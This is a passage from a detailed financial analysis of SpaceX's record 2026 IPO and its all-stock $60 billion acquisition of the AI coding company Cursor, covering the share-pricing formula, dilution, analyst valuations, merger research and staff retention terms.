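Granda mainly argued that SpaceX had in effect admitted that xAI was far behind. xAI had not produced a leading model despite two advantages over its competitors, live data from X and an enormous supply of chips. If xAI had been competitive, he reasoned, SpaceX would not have needed to pay between $10 billion and $60 billion for outsiders to train coding models on SpaceX's own computers. He saw no sign that the gap was narrowing, since several of xAI's founders had left, a restructuring had followed, and Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new features at a record pace.

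Musk's own remark about Grok supports the conclusion that SpaceX was behind. SpaceX's interest in Cursor is weaker evidence, because Cursor's customers and data would have been valuable to any AI company. OpenAI had considered buying Cursor in 2025, when OpenAI's models were among the best available. Better evidence is how much SpaceX was willing to promise and how little business Grok had won among programmers before the deal.

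Granda then listed what SpaceX was spending to catch up. It had valued xAI at $250 billion in the February merger. xAI had spent $13 billion on chips and data centers in 2025, and in March SpaceX had paid down about $17.5 billion of xAI's debt. The Cursor deal committed SpaceX to at least another $10 billion. Granda also cited a report in The Information that xAI expected to lose money until at least 2029.

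Granda thought that spending clouded an otherwise attractive IPO. He valued SpaceX's rockets and satellites at around $1.5 trillion, while the rumored IPO valuation was $2 trillion. He called the remaining $500 billion a "narrative premium", meaning that investors would be paying for a story about AI. He asked how much more money xAI would need to become competitive, and whether SpaceX would do better to spend it on Starlink and Starship, its new rocket. These were fair questions, because Starlink was earning the company's profit and AI was consuming it. Investors still bought the shares in June, but their willingness to pay the price doesn't show that it was justified.

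Granda was less accurate about how SpaceX would decide. He expected SpaceX to buy Cursor only if Cursor could train a coding model on Colossus that rivaled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, and otherwise to pay the $10 billion. The option contained no such test, and SpaceX exercised it after only eight weeks. Granda also read the difference between the funding round's $50 billion valuation and the $60 billion price as a premium for the risk that training might fail. A simpler explanation is that a buyer usually pays more per share for control of a company than an investor pays for a small stake.

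Granda's warning about Cursor's customers has held up better. He feared that SpaceX would drive some of them away by steering them toward Grok instead of letting them choose freely among models. The first serious threat to that choice came from a supplier, OpenAI, which decided after the closing to withdraw its models. OpenAI said it could not trust Musk's company to follow its terms of service, according to a Wired report summarized by Simplify, a jobs website. Wired described Cursor as a $1 billion customer, so OpenAI was prepared to give up substantial revenue.

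Granda also counted it as an advantage for SpaceX that it could leave Cursor's details out of its prospectus because it had not yet bought the company. But the first public version did include some of them, and by 21 May Fortune (2026) had reported Cursor's assets, cash, liabilities and termination fee from it. SpaceX's account of the deal gave no revenue or profit figure, so people deciding in June whether to buy SpaceX shares could not see whether Cursor made money.

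## June 2026: the record IPO and the choice to pay in shares

SpaceX priced its IPO on 11 June 2026, raising at least $75 billion, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. On 16 June it signed the agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion. SpaceX paid Cursor's owners in newly created shares and kept the money from the IPO.

### How much the IPO raised

News reports put the IPO at $75 billion, $85.7 billion or about $86 billion. The $75 billion figure covers only the base offering, in which SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). SpaceX also gave the underwriters (the banks that buy new shares from a company and resell them to investors) 30 days to buy another 83,333,333 shares at the same price.

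Bankers call this kind of option a greenshoe. The underwriters first sell more shares than the base offering contains, in this case up to 15% more. If the price rises, they use the option to buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they buy them on the market instead, which helps to support the price. SpaceX's shares rose, and Reuters' *SpaceX IPO haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) reported that the underwriters had exercised the whole option by 15 June.

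| | Base offering | With the underwriters' extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Gross proceeds (what investors paid) | $75.0 billion | $86.25 billion |
| Net proceeds (what SpaceX kept) | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) called the $85.7 billion gross, but the company's prospectus and second-quarter results called it net, and 638,888,888 shares at $135 come to $86.25 billion. Lazarus (2026), in *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, used the gross figure. The underwriters took no commission on the extra shares, so the difference of about $550 million between gross and net is the cost of the base offering, or 0.7% of what it raised.

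The previous record belonged to the oil company Saudi Aramco, which went public in 2019. Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) gives Aramco's total as $29.4 billion, while GovConWire gives $25.6 billion. Aramco first raised the smaller amount, then reached the larger one when its own underwriters took extra shares. SpaceX raised about 2.9 times as much as Aramco on either basis.

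At $135 a share, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion. New investors paid $75 billion for 4.2% of the company in the base offering, according to SpaceX's prospectus. Musk and all the earlier investors had paid in about $81 billion for the other 95.8%.

The shares opened at $150 on Friday 12 June and closed at $160.95, 19% above the offering price, according to CBS News' *SpaceX stock soars 19% on first day of trading*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies IPOs, told CBS that the jump was "not a moonshot". The gain went to the buyers in the offering. SpaceX would have raised about $16.6 billion more if it had sold the same shares at Friday's closing price.

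The Miami Herald's *SpaceX's Stock Surges on First Full Day of Trading* reported that the price rose another 19.6% on Monday. It closed at $192.46 that day and passed $211 on Tuesday morning, after SpaceX announced the Cursor agreement. The highest price in mid-June was $225.64, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026).

### The agreement of 16 June

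SpaceX's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed US company files about a major event, included the merger agreement. The agreement kept the pricing rule that SpaceX had described in its prospectus:

number of new shares = $60 billion ÷ SpaceX's volume-weighted average share price (VWAP) over the seven trading days before closing

The table shows how much the number of shares could vary across prices that SpaceX's stock had already reached within days of its listing.

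| Average price before closing | New shares | Cursor holders' stake in SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| $135.00 (IPO price) | 444 million | 3.3% |
| $160.95 (close on 12 June) | 373 million | 2.8% |
| $192.46 (close on 15 June) | 312 million | 2.3% |
| $225.64 (highest price in mid-June) | 266 million | 2.0% |

These percentages use the 13.16 billion shares that SpaceX expected to have after the IPO. That total includes 1.3 billion shares that Musk keeps only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds either a Mars colony of a million people or very large data centers beyond Earth. Without those shares, each stake in the table would be about a tenth larger.

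In 2025, SpaceX agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite company, for cash and a fixed number of shares, about 262 million. Those shares were worth about $35 billion at the IPO price and $50 billion at the close on 15 June, so the rise in SpaceX's stock made the EchoStar purchase more expensive. Under the Cursor agreement, the same rise would have reduced the number of shares due.

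### Cash, debt or shares

SpaceX would not use IPO proceeds for Cursor, according to the Reuters report carried in Stockopedia's *SpaceX locks in $60 billion Cursor deal to close gap with rivals*. SpaceX had already said in its prospectus that any purchase after the IPO would be in shares. Only the $10 billion exit cost would have come out of its cash. Many readers probably thought the IPO was funding the purchase because they saw the two events side by side. CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), for example, correctly described a purchase in stock, but its summary line mentioned only the IPO and the $75 billion it had raised for SpaceX's expansion.

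SpaceX could have paid cash once it was listed. At the end of March it had only $15.9 billion. By the end of June, after the IPO and a bond sale, it had $100 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell. Buying Cursor with cash would have used 60% of that.

SpaceX had other plans for the IPO proceeds. Its prospectus listed AI computing infrastructure, launch sites and rockets, and satellites, but left management free to change the allocation. SpaceX (2026) reported $18.4 billion of capital spending in the second quarter, up from $10.1 billion in the first quarter and $2.8 billion a year earlier. AI accounted for $15.8 billion, or 86%. Analysts had expected total capital spending of roughly $13 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Patra and Kapadia noted that analysts sharply raised their forecasts of future spending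 after the results.

If SpaceX had paid for Cursor in cash, the remaining $40 billion would have covered just over two quarters of capital spending at that rate. Its operations also bring in cash, but they generated only $6.8 billion in 2025, when capital spending was $20.7 billion. SpaceX would soon have had to borrow or sell more shares to keep building data centers.

SpaceX did borrow that month, selling $25 billion of notes in its first bond issue. The notes had maturities from 5 to 30 years and an average interest rate of 5.855%. This money was not for Cursor either. SpaceX (2026) said it would first repay a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that a company expects to replace with longer-term financing, so the notes added at most about $5 billion of new money.

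At the same average rate, borrowing $60 billion for Cursor would have cost about $3.5 billion a year in interest. That is most of the $4.4 billion that Starlink's segment, the only profitable one, earned from operations in 2025. The real rate would probably have been higher, because lenders charge more as a borrower's debt grows. SpaceX's debt and finance leases were about $39.3 billion after the bond sale, according to the broker XTB, and another $60 billion would have raised them to about two and a half times that. SpaceX had also told investors it aimed to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which indicates a relatively low risk of default.

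| Way to pay $60 billion | Immediate effect on SpaceX | Continuing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Cash and securities fall from $100 billion to $40 billion | Less money for data centers, rockets and satellites |
| Debt | Debt and leases rise from about $39 billion to $99 billion | About $3.5 billion of interest a year, plus repayment |
| Shares, at the 15 June price | 312 million new shares | About 2.3% of all future profits |

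Paying in shares used no cash and created no debt, but its cost has no upper limit. A lender gets back the loan plus interest, however well the borrower does. Cursor's former owners, as long as they keep their shares, receive 2.3% of whatever SpaceX becomes worth. If SpaceX's value tripled, the shares it issued for Cursor would be worth $180 billion. Shares were therefore the cheapest choice only if the market was already valuing SpaceX generously, or if SpaceX could earn more on the cash than the shares cost.

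SpaceX could also have raised the $60 billion for Cursor by selling more shares in the IPO at $135. It would have needed to sell 444 million, plus slightly more to cover commissions. At the price on 15 June, it needed only 312 million. When the companies signed, it therefore looked as if waiting for the market to set a price would save existing shareholders about one percentage point of ownership.

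### What the listing contributed

The IPO gave SpaceX's shares the market price that the pricing rule requires. The two companies therefore did not have to negotiate SpaceX's value, on which reasonable estimates differed by more than a trillion dollars. SpaceX did not use the IPO's proceeds to pay for Cursor.

However, the price came from trading in a small part of the company. The IPO put 639 million shares into public hands, just under 5% of the total, and Musk and other insiders could not yet sell theirs. A price set by a limited number of buyers and sellers may not hold when much more stock comes onto the market. The 312 million shares for Cursor alone equaled about half the number sold in the IPO. On the day of the signing, the stock market news service Briefing.com wrote in *SpaceX moves sharply higher again* (2026) that the stock was still in "early post-IPO price discovery", meaning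 that investors had not yet settled on what it was worth.

The listing also meant that Cursor's owners could eventually sell their SpaceX shares on an exchange. SpaceX issued the shares under an exemption for sales that involve no public offering, and holders of such shares usually can't resell them until a set period has passed or the company has registered them for resale. Access to a public market matters to venture capital funds, which have to return money to their own investors, and to employees who hold much of their wealth in one company's stock.

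SpaceX could also act quickly. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote when a company issues new stock equal to 20% or more of its existing shares for an acquisition, and the Cursor purchase was far below that threshold. A vote would not have changed the outcome, since Musk controlled more than 80% of the votes. Granda, the PitchBook analyst, told Lazarus that this control lets SpaceX move faster than any normal large company.

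### Did SpaceX pay with expensive shares?

Both Fortune articles about the payment observed that SpaceX's stock was very highly priced, but they drew opposite lessons from this. On 4 June, Tully warned that SpaceX's shares could be "vastly overvalued" and that Cursor was also expensive, at 20 to 30 times its annualized revenue. He thought that being able to pay in such highly priced shares would tempt SpaceX to make more purchases that depend on enormous future growth. He pointed to a new sentence in the prospectus stating that SpaceX might issue a significant amount of equity in future transactions.

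The rise in SpaceX's share price after the IPO reduced the number of shares needed to buy Cursor from 444 million at the IPO price to 312 million at the close on 15 June. It did not reduce the cost, because $60 billion of stock was still worth $60 billion at the market price, and SpaceX's shareholders would have had the gain whether or not the company bought Cursor. Lazarus was therefore wrong to argue on 16 June that the purchase had in theory cost Musk "almost nothing" because it would take less than a tenth of the roughly $740 billion in market value SpaceX had gained since the IPO. Granda was more careful, telling Lazarus that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels".

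#### SpaceX's revenue multiple and Cursor's

SpaceX's revenue multiple was far higher than the one it paid for Cursor. On 16 June SpaceX traded at about 141 times its 2025 revenue, or 78 times the 2026 revenue forecast by Morningstar's analyst, according to the firm's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026). Its multiple of forecast revenue was more than three times that of the chipmaker Broadcom, the next most expensive company in Morningstar's comparison, and 26 times Amazon's.

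The fairest comparison uses annualized revenue for both companies. Cursor's price was 15 to 23 times its annualized revenue, while SpaceX's mid-June share price valued it at about 84 times its own, based on second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion, or $31.3 billion annualized. SpaceX was thus using its shares to buy a company valued at a much lower multiple. Existing shareholders would give up 2.3% of the company, but with Cursor's sales added, they would have a claim on 6% to 10% more revenue than before.

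A dollar of Cursor's revenue was worth much less than a dollar of SpaceX's. SpaceX's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing its products, was 55% in the second quarter, while Cursor's had only just turned positive in April. SpaceX's annualized gross profit was about $17.3 billion, so investors were paying roughly 152 times gross profit for it. At $60 billion, Cursor would have been equally expensive if its gross profit were about $395 million a year, which is a margin of 10% on revenue of $4 billion or 15% on $2.6 billion. If its annualized gross profit was still below $395 million in June, Cursor was more expensive than SpaceX by this measure.

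#### Morningstar's valuation

Morningstar made the most specific case that SpaceX's shares were overvalued. It estimated that they were worth $62 each, down from $63 before the Cursor announcement and less than a third of the market price. At the 15 June price, Cursor would have received 312 million shares, which would be worth only about $20 billion at $63 each. If Morningstar was right, existing shareholders would gain from the purchase as long as Cursor was worth more than that.

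Morningstar's conclusion that the purchase was roughly value-neutral is weak evidence of what Cursor was worth, because SpaceX was so much larger. Even if Cursor had been worth nothing, issuing 312 million shares for it would have lowered Morningstar's estimate from $63 a share to about $61.50, which also rounds to $62. The one-dollar change is therefore consistent with Morningstar valuing Cursor at $20 billion or at close to zero.

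In Morningstar's best case, stronger AI revenue raised the value of a SpaceX share from $154 to $169, a gain of about $200 billion for the whole company. The average across all its scenarios still fell slightly, so the less favorable ones must have become worse or more likely. Morningstar in effect treated Cursor as a bet with a large payoff if SpaceX's AI business succeeded and a loss otherwise. Even the best-case value was well below the stock's trading price on 16 June.

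#### The opposing case

Other analysts thought the shares were cheap. The price targets listed on Google's page for the stock in June and July ranged from $115, from the research firm CFRA, to $800, from the investment bank Raymond James. If Morgan Stanley's target of $300 was right, the 312 million shares SpaceX was paying for Cursor were worth $94 billion, far more than $60 billion. At Raymond James's target, they were worth about $249 billion.

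These high targets deserve some suspicion. Raymond James, Morgan Stanley and RBC, which set targets of $800, $300 and $225, had all helped to sell the IPO. Wedbush, Daiwa, MoffettNathanson and CFRA, which did not underwrite it, set targets between $115 and $190, all below the 15 June closing price. Conflicts of interest may not explain the difference, since banks have rules to keep their analysts independent of their dealmakers, and a bank that believes in a company may be more likely to underwrite its shares.

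Even if SpaceX's shares were overpriced, that would not make a poor acquisition worthwhile, because SpaceX could in principle sell the same shares for cash and spend the money on data centers or keep it. Buying Cursor was the better use of the stock only if Cursor was worth more than anything else the stock could have bought. But SpaceX could hardly have sold another $60 billion of shares for cash just after the largest IPO in history without pushing down the price. Cursor's owners had already agreed to take that amount at the market price, so the purchase let SpaceX issue more stock at that price than it probably could have otherwise.

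Granda made a similar argument. In April he had expected the decision to depend on the joint coding model. By June he thought it was an easy decision almost regardless of how good the model became, because SpaceX could pay for a scarce company in highly priced stock and keep it from competitors. His view had changed more because SpaceX's share price had risen than because of anything he had learned about Cursor.

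The rise in SpaceX's shares after news of the purchase is poor evidence of what investors thought Cursor would add. The shares rose about 10% in early trading on 16 June, which put the company on course to add about $247 billion in market value, four times the price of Cursor. But they had risen by nearly 20% on each of the two previous trading days without any such news, and the purchase was widely expected.

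### What research says about paying in highly valued stock

Economists have studied whether companies use expensive shares to buy other companies, and who gains when they do. Shleifer and Vishny (2003), in *Stock Market Driven Acquisitions*, built an influential model of such deals. They assumed that the stock market misprices companies, that managers know this, and that the merger itself creates no lasting value. Let S be the market's valuation of each unit of the merged company's assets, and P the price the buyer pays for each unit of the target's. When the buyer pays in stock, its shareholders gain this fraction of the target's true long-run value:

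1 − P/S

Suppose the market values the merged company's assets at $10 per unit and the buyer pays $8 per unit for the target in shares. Even if the assets are really worth only $4 per unit, the buyer's shareholders gain a fifth of the target's true value. If the buyer paid the $8 in cash, it would lose half its money. A buyer with overpriced stock can profit from a purchase that looks too expensive if the market overprices the combined company even more.

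In this model, the target's shareholders lose if they hold the buyer's stock until the overpricing ends. Shleifer and Vishny explained that the target still agrees to the deal because the people who decide for it expect to sell the buyer's shares soon or benefit from the sale in some other way. That could apply to Cursor's venture investors, who would want to cash out at some point. It fits less well with founders and employees who planned to stay, unless they also sold their shares early.

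An earlier study, Loughran and Vijh (1997), followed 947 acquisitions made between 1970 and 1989. Over five years, buyers that completed mergers paid in stock earned 25% less than comparable companies, while those that made cash offers directly to the target's shareholders earned 61.7% more. The poor returns after stock mergers could mean that the purchases destroyed value, or that the buyers' shares were overpriced and due to fall anyway.

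Savor and Lu (2009) separated the two explanations in *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* They compared companies that completed their purchases with companies whose bids failed for reasons unrelated to the buyer's own value, such as an objection from regulators. Among companies bidding with stock, those whose bids failed did significantly worse afterwards than those whose bids succeeded. The gap was widest for the most highly priced bidders, and Savor and Lu found no such difference for cash bids. Their results support the view that overpriced companies protect their long-term shareholders by buying other businesses with stock. The buyers' shares could still fall, but they fell less than they would have without the acquisition.

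Companies also commonly start buying others soon after they go public. *Going Public to Acquire?* (Celikyurt, Sevilir and Shivdasani, 2010) compared newly listed US companies with established ones in the same industries and found that the newly listed ones made more acquisitions. Their IPOs helped by bringing in cash and creating shares that they could use as payment or sell later to raise more. Acquisitions contributed as much to these companies' growth as research or capital spending did. SpaceX followed this pattern unusually quickly and on an unusually large scale. Four days after its first day of trading, it agreed to an acquisition worth about twice its capital spending for the first half of 2026.

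SpaceX was less certain to gain from paying in expensive stock than the buyer in Shleifer and Vishny's model, which leaves out the time between signing and closing. SpaceX's agreement fixed the price in dollars but set the number of shares two months later, so any overpricing had to last until August to benefit its existing shareholders. If the stock had fallen to Morningstar's figure of $62 a share before the closing, SpaceX would have issued about 968 million shares for Cursor, or 6.9% of the enlarged company.

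## June to August 2026: a falling share price and the shares issued at closing

SpaceX's share price fell before the closing, though not as far as $62. It peaked at $225.64 in mid-June and reached $108.10 on 5 August, 20% below the IPO price. On 14 August, the day the purchase closed, the shares were up about 3.6% at $136.20, according to The Next Web. The agreement fixed Cursor's price in dollars, so SpaceX had to issue many more shares than it would have in June.

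### Why the share price fell

SpaceX's shares fell almost 14% on 5 August and hit a record low, according to a news report reposted by Autobound (2026), a sales-data company. SpaceX had just published its first quarterly results as a listed company. Revenue beat analysts' forecasts by 14.6%, as Patra and Kapadia noted, but capital spending was about $5 billion higher than forecast. The AI division made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $2.56 billion, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026).

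Investors were also expecting a lot more stock to come onto the market. A lock-up bars certain holders from selling for a period after an IPO, and SpaceX's first lock-up release was due on 6 August. Condon (2026), in *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream*, noted the day before that insiders would soon be able to sell. The release covered about 912 million shares, 1.4 times as many as SpaceX had sold in the IPO. Shareholders who expect heavy selling have a reason to sell first. When the release came, the share price rose by more than 6%, so fear of the release may have lowered the price more than the selling itself did. The results and the release came too close together to separate their effects on the price.

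Most of the decline came before the one-day fall of almost 14% to about $108. That fall implies a price of around $125 the day before, so the shares had already lost about $100 from their peak. They had risen by nearly 20% a day in June, when the public held less than 5% of the company, and much of the later decline reversed that rise.

The Cursor purchase can explain very little of the fall in SpaceX's share price. A lower price did mean issuing more new shares, which in a small company can push the price down further and lead to still more shares. But even at $108.10, SpaceX would have needed only about 271 million more shares than at the $211 price on the morning of the signing. Those extra shares were about 2% of the company, while the share price had fallen by about half.

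### Who bore the cost of the fall

The table shows how many shares $60 billion buys at different prices. The counts are fully diluted, meaning they include employees' options and unvested share awards. The last column uses the 13.18 billion SpaceX shares outstanding in late July.

| SpaceX share price | Date | Shares for $60 billion | Stake in the enlarged SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| $211.00 | Morning of 16 June | 284 million | 2.1% |
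| $135.00 | IPO price, 11 June | 444 million | 3.3% |
| About $129 | Estimated average used at closing | 465 million | 3.4% |
| $108.10 | Low of 5 August | 555 million | 4.0% |

SpaceX's existing shareholders bore this risk until the closing. Their shares lost value, and SpaceX also diluted their stakes by issuing Cursor's owners about 180 million more shares than it would have at the $211 price. If the agreement had fixed the number of shares at 284 million, Cursor's owners would have received stock worth about $37 billion at closing.

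Some merger agreements limit this risk with a collar, which stops the number of shares from rising once the buyer's share price falls below a set level. The formula in the merger agreement, included in SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), has no such limit. Cursor also could not have used the falling price as a reason to withdraw. Under the agreement, a change in SpaceX's share price does not by itself count as a "material adverse effect", the kind of serious damage that usually lets one side refuse to complete a merger.

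The risk of a change in SpaceX's share price passed gradually to Cursor's owners over the seven trading days before closing. Each day that ended fixed another part of the average price used to set the number of shares they would receive, so they bore more of the gain or loss from later price changes. After closing, every $1 change in SpaceX's share price changed the value of the stock they had received by about $390 million.

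### Regulatory clearance and the closing date

SpaceX and Cursor could not complete the merger until regulators cleared it. Their agreement required them to comply with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait before completing it. In June, SpaceX said it expected to close in the third quarter. On 13 August, SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported that the regulatory procedures were complete, and the companies completed the merger the next day.

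The timing of the clearance affected the number of shares. The companies had to close within four business days of meeting the last condition, unless they agreed on another date. They closed on Friday 14 August, which suggests that they met that condition on or after Monday 10 August. The seven trading days used for the average ran from 5 to 13 August, starting with the day of the record low.

If the companies had closed the deal one trading day later, 14 August would have replaced 5 August in the average share price. Assuming that SpaceX's shares closed near their low on 5 August and that each day had equal weight, the average would have been about $4 higher. SpaceX would then have issued about 14 million fewer shares, worth roughly $1.9 billion.

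SpaceX also accepted the risk that Cursor's suppliers would object to the new owner. A buyer can usually walk away if the target's business deteriorates badly before closing, but SpaceX agreed not to count any harm that the deal itself caused to Cursor's relationships with suppliers, including "business or model partners". OpenAI announced the withdrawal of its models two weeks after the closing. SpaceX would probably still have had to complete the purchase if the announcement had come two weeks before it.

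### What SpaceX issued on 14 August

SpaceX gave the final numbers in a filing on the day of the closing. Nordqvist and TMTPost's *SpaceX完成收购Cursor*, a Chinese news report, set out the same four components. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share, usually after a period of work, and it vests once the employee has met the conditions. An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price.

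| What Cursor's holders had | What they received from SpaceX | Value at $129 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Common and preferred stock | 389,289,254 Class A shares | $50.3 billion |
| Vested stock units | 1,752,426 Class A shares, before tax withholding | $0.2 billion |
| Unvested stock units | About 29.1 million unvested SpaceX units | $3.8 billion |
| Options | Options on about 44.4 million SpaceX shares | $5.7 billion, before exercise prices |
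| Total | About 464.5 million | $60 billion |

The $60 billion covered the stock units and options as well as the 389 million shares, 464.5 million in all. Dividing by that total gives about $129, the best estimate of the average share price that SpaceX used. This is lower than the market price of $136.20 on closing day, as one would expect from an average that included 5 August. Dividing by the 389 million shares alone gives $154, $18 above the closing-day price, but that figure is misleading because it leaves out the stock units and options.

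Autobound's estimate of the stock's value shows the same confusion. It valued the 389 million shares at around $60 billion at the market price of the time, but they were worth $53 billion at $136.20 a share. The whole package, including options before deducting their exercise prices, was worth about $63.3 billion on closing day. Cursor's holders had gained about $3.3 billion on paper because the share price that day was higher than the average.

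#### How the agreement counted options

The purchase cost SpaceX slightly less than $60 billion because the agreement counted each option as a full share when setting the price per share. Suppose a company sells for $100 and has nine shares and one option with an exercise price of $4. If the buyer counts the option as a full share, it pays $10 per share. The nine shares cost $90, and the option is worth $6 because its holder still has to pay $4 to get a $10 share. The buyer therefore spends $96.

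Many merger agreements correct for this by adding the exercise price to the purchase price. Each share would then get $10.40, and the total would be exactly $100. In the Cursor agreement, SpaceX ruled out that increase and counted every option in full. SpaceX therefore saved the total exercise price of Cursor's options, a figure it did not publish. The saving was probably small compared with $60 billion, since Cursor had granted many of the options when its shares were worth much less.

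#### New awards before the closing

Cursor gave its employees many more stock units between April and August. It had about 40.2 million shares outstanding on 18 April. If that number barely changed, each Cursor share became about 9.7 SpaceX shares. At that ratio, the 30.9 million SpaceX shares and units that replaced Cursor's stock units correspond to about 3.2 million Cursor units, up from 1.8 million in April.

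The additional 1.4 million units were worth roughly $1.75 billion. Because the $60 billion price was fixed, the new units reduced what Cursor's other owners received but didn't change the total that SpaceX's shareholders paid. SpaceX's shareholders benefited if the new awards persuaded engineers to stay, since employees generally lose unvested units when they leave.

### Dilution of ownership and of votes

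The 391 million Class A shares issued for Cursor's stock and vested units equaled about 3% of the shares SpaceX already had outstanding. Someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the closing owned about 0.97% afterwards. Including all the unvested units and options raises the new shares to about 3.5% of the old total, which matches Tully's June estimate. SpaceX will not issue some of those additional shares if employees leave before their awards vest.

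The 13.18 billion shares outstanding probably include the 1.3 billion that Musk keeps only if SpaceX meets very ambitious targets. Excluding those shares, the immediate dilution was about 3.3%.

The new shares carried only about 0.6% of the votes, because Class B shares have ten votes each. For example, a company with 60 Class A shares and 40 Class B shares has 100 shares but 460 votes. Three new Class A shares would add 3% to its shares but less than 0.7% to its votes.

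The purchase reduced Musk's 82.4% share of the votes by only about half a percentage point. The other shareholders gave up the same proportion of their economic interest as he did, and their votes already had little influence.

### What the founders and investors received

Each founder's 4.5% stake became about 21 million SpaceX shares, worth $2.7 billion at the agreed price. The four founders together received about $10.8 billion in stock.

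SpaceX listed in the merger agreement how many shares Cursor sold in each funding round, which allows a rough estimate of what the investors gained. Each Cursor share was exchanged for 9.7 SpaceX shares, worth about $1,250 at $129 per SpaceX share. Investors in the November 2025 round had paid about $620 per Cursor share.

| Funding round | Investors paid | Value at closing | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
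| Seed, September 2023 | $8 million | $6.6 billion | About 820 |
| Series A, August 2024 | $60 million | $6.4 billion | About 106 |
| Series B, January 2025 | $105 million | $1.9 billion | About 18 |
| Series C, June 2025 | $900 million | $4.8 billion | About 5 |
| Series D, November 2025 | $2.3 billion | $4.6 billion | About 2 |
| Total | $3.37 billion | $24.3 billion | About 7 |

The seed multiple is the least certain, because the agreement lists two classes of seed stock and investors may have paid more than $8 million for the two combined. The table shows the value of the shares sold in each round, regardless of who owned them by August. Investors may have resold some of those shares, and the stakes of individual firms such as Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz are not public.

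If OpenAI's startup fund had kept its seed shares, it would have become a SpaceX shareholder two weeks before OpenAI announced that it was cutting Cursor off.

Most of the money went to people who had not bought stock in the funding rounds. Cursor's common stock, which founders and employees typically hold, was worth about $26 billion, and the stock units and options were worth another $9.7 billion. Preferred stock, which startup investors usually buy, often entitles its holders to get their money back first if the company is sold cheaply. At $60 billion that right made no difference, and SpaceX exchanged common and preferred shares at the same ratio.

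The sellers probably owed no US tax when they exchanged their stock. SpaceX and Cursor designed the merger to qualify as a reorganization under US tax law, which generally lets shareholders defer tax until they sell the shares they receive. If SpaceX had paid cash, Cursor's founders and early investors would have faced tax on almost their entire gain at once. Deferral gives them a reason to hold their SpaceX stock, although holding it keeps much of their wealth in one volatile company.

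### When the sellers could sell

Cursor's owners could not immediately sell their new shares on the market, because SpaceX had issued them in a private placement. Under Rule 144, a US securities regulation, holders of such shares must normally wait six months before selling them on the market if the company files regular reports with the US securities regulator. For Cursor's owners, the wait ends in mid-February 2027, unless SpaceX registers the shares for resale earlier.

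The merger agreement also included a form for an IPO lock-up and, as Benzinga noted, provisions on lock-ups and resale. SpaceX's other early shareholders were subject to a lock-up that ended in stages, with the last general release on 8 December 2026. Musk's shares stay locked until June 2027. If Cursor's owners were on the general schedule, Rule 144 would keep most of them from selling until about two months after the last general release.

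Shleifer and Vishny's explanation, that a target's owners accept overpriced stock because they expect to sell it soon, is less convincing here because Cursor's investors had to hold their SpaceX shares for months after the closing. They had agreed to accept the shares in April, before the shares had a market price, and their only protection was the seven-day average, which covered falls before the closing. Some of them must have thought that SpaceX's stock was worth owning, or that $60 billion was high enough to leave room for a large fall. At half the closing average, the Series D investors would still have roughly broken even, and earlier investors would have made a profit.

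Employees with stock units or options may have been able to sell sooner than venture funds that had owned Cursor stock, because SpaceX promised to register the shares behind those awards as soon as practicable after the closing. Registration removes the six-month wait for most employees, although a lock-up or the company's trading rules could still stop them from selling.

### Keeping Cursor's staff

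SpaceX was paying far more than Cursor's cash and other assets were worth, so it needed the company's engineers to stay. Founders and early employees were the hardest to keep, because they usually own much of their stock outright by the time a company is sold and can leave at closing with everything they have earned.

SpaceX dealt with this through what the merger filing calls revest agreements. Employees who sign one accept new conditions on shares they already own, and usually have to keep working for a set time to earn them again. If a founder with $2.7 billion of stock put half of it under such conditions for two years, leaving after one year could cost the founder several hundred million dollars. These figures are illustrative, since the public accounts of the deal do not give the actual proportions or periods. Some employees signed before the merger agreement, and Cursor had to try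 to get others on an agreed list to sign before the closing.

Other employees kept their existing vesting schedules when their Cursor awards became SpaceX units, with the number of units adjusted by the exchange ratio. SpaceX also gave these employees some protection if it dismissed them, but did not publish the details. The unvested units, worth about $3.8 billion at closing, were the wider staff's most direct financial incentive to stay, and their value now depends on SpaceX's share price.

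SpaceX promised that for a year after the closing, employees' combined base pay and target cash bonuses would be no lower than they had been at Cursor. Other benefits had to remain broadly comparable, and severance pay could not become less generous. The promise did not cover new stock grants, which can be worth more than salary at a fast-growing AI company. It also did not guarantee anyone a job, and individual employees have no right to enforce it.

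## Where the deal ranks among technology and AI acquisitions

By headline price, Cursor was the fifth-largest completed technology acquisition when the deal closed in August 2026. SpaceX's purchase of xAI ranks first, followed by those of VMware, Activision Blizzard and EMC. Other reasonable ways of counting put Cursor between third and eighth, which supports Advisor Perspectives' description of it as "one of the largest tech acquisitions ever".

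### The largest deals

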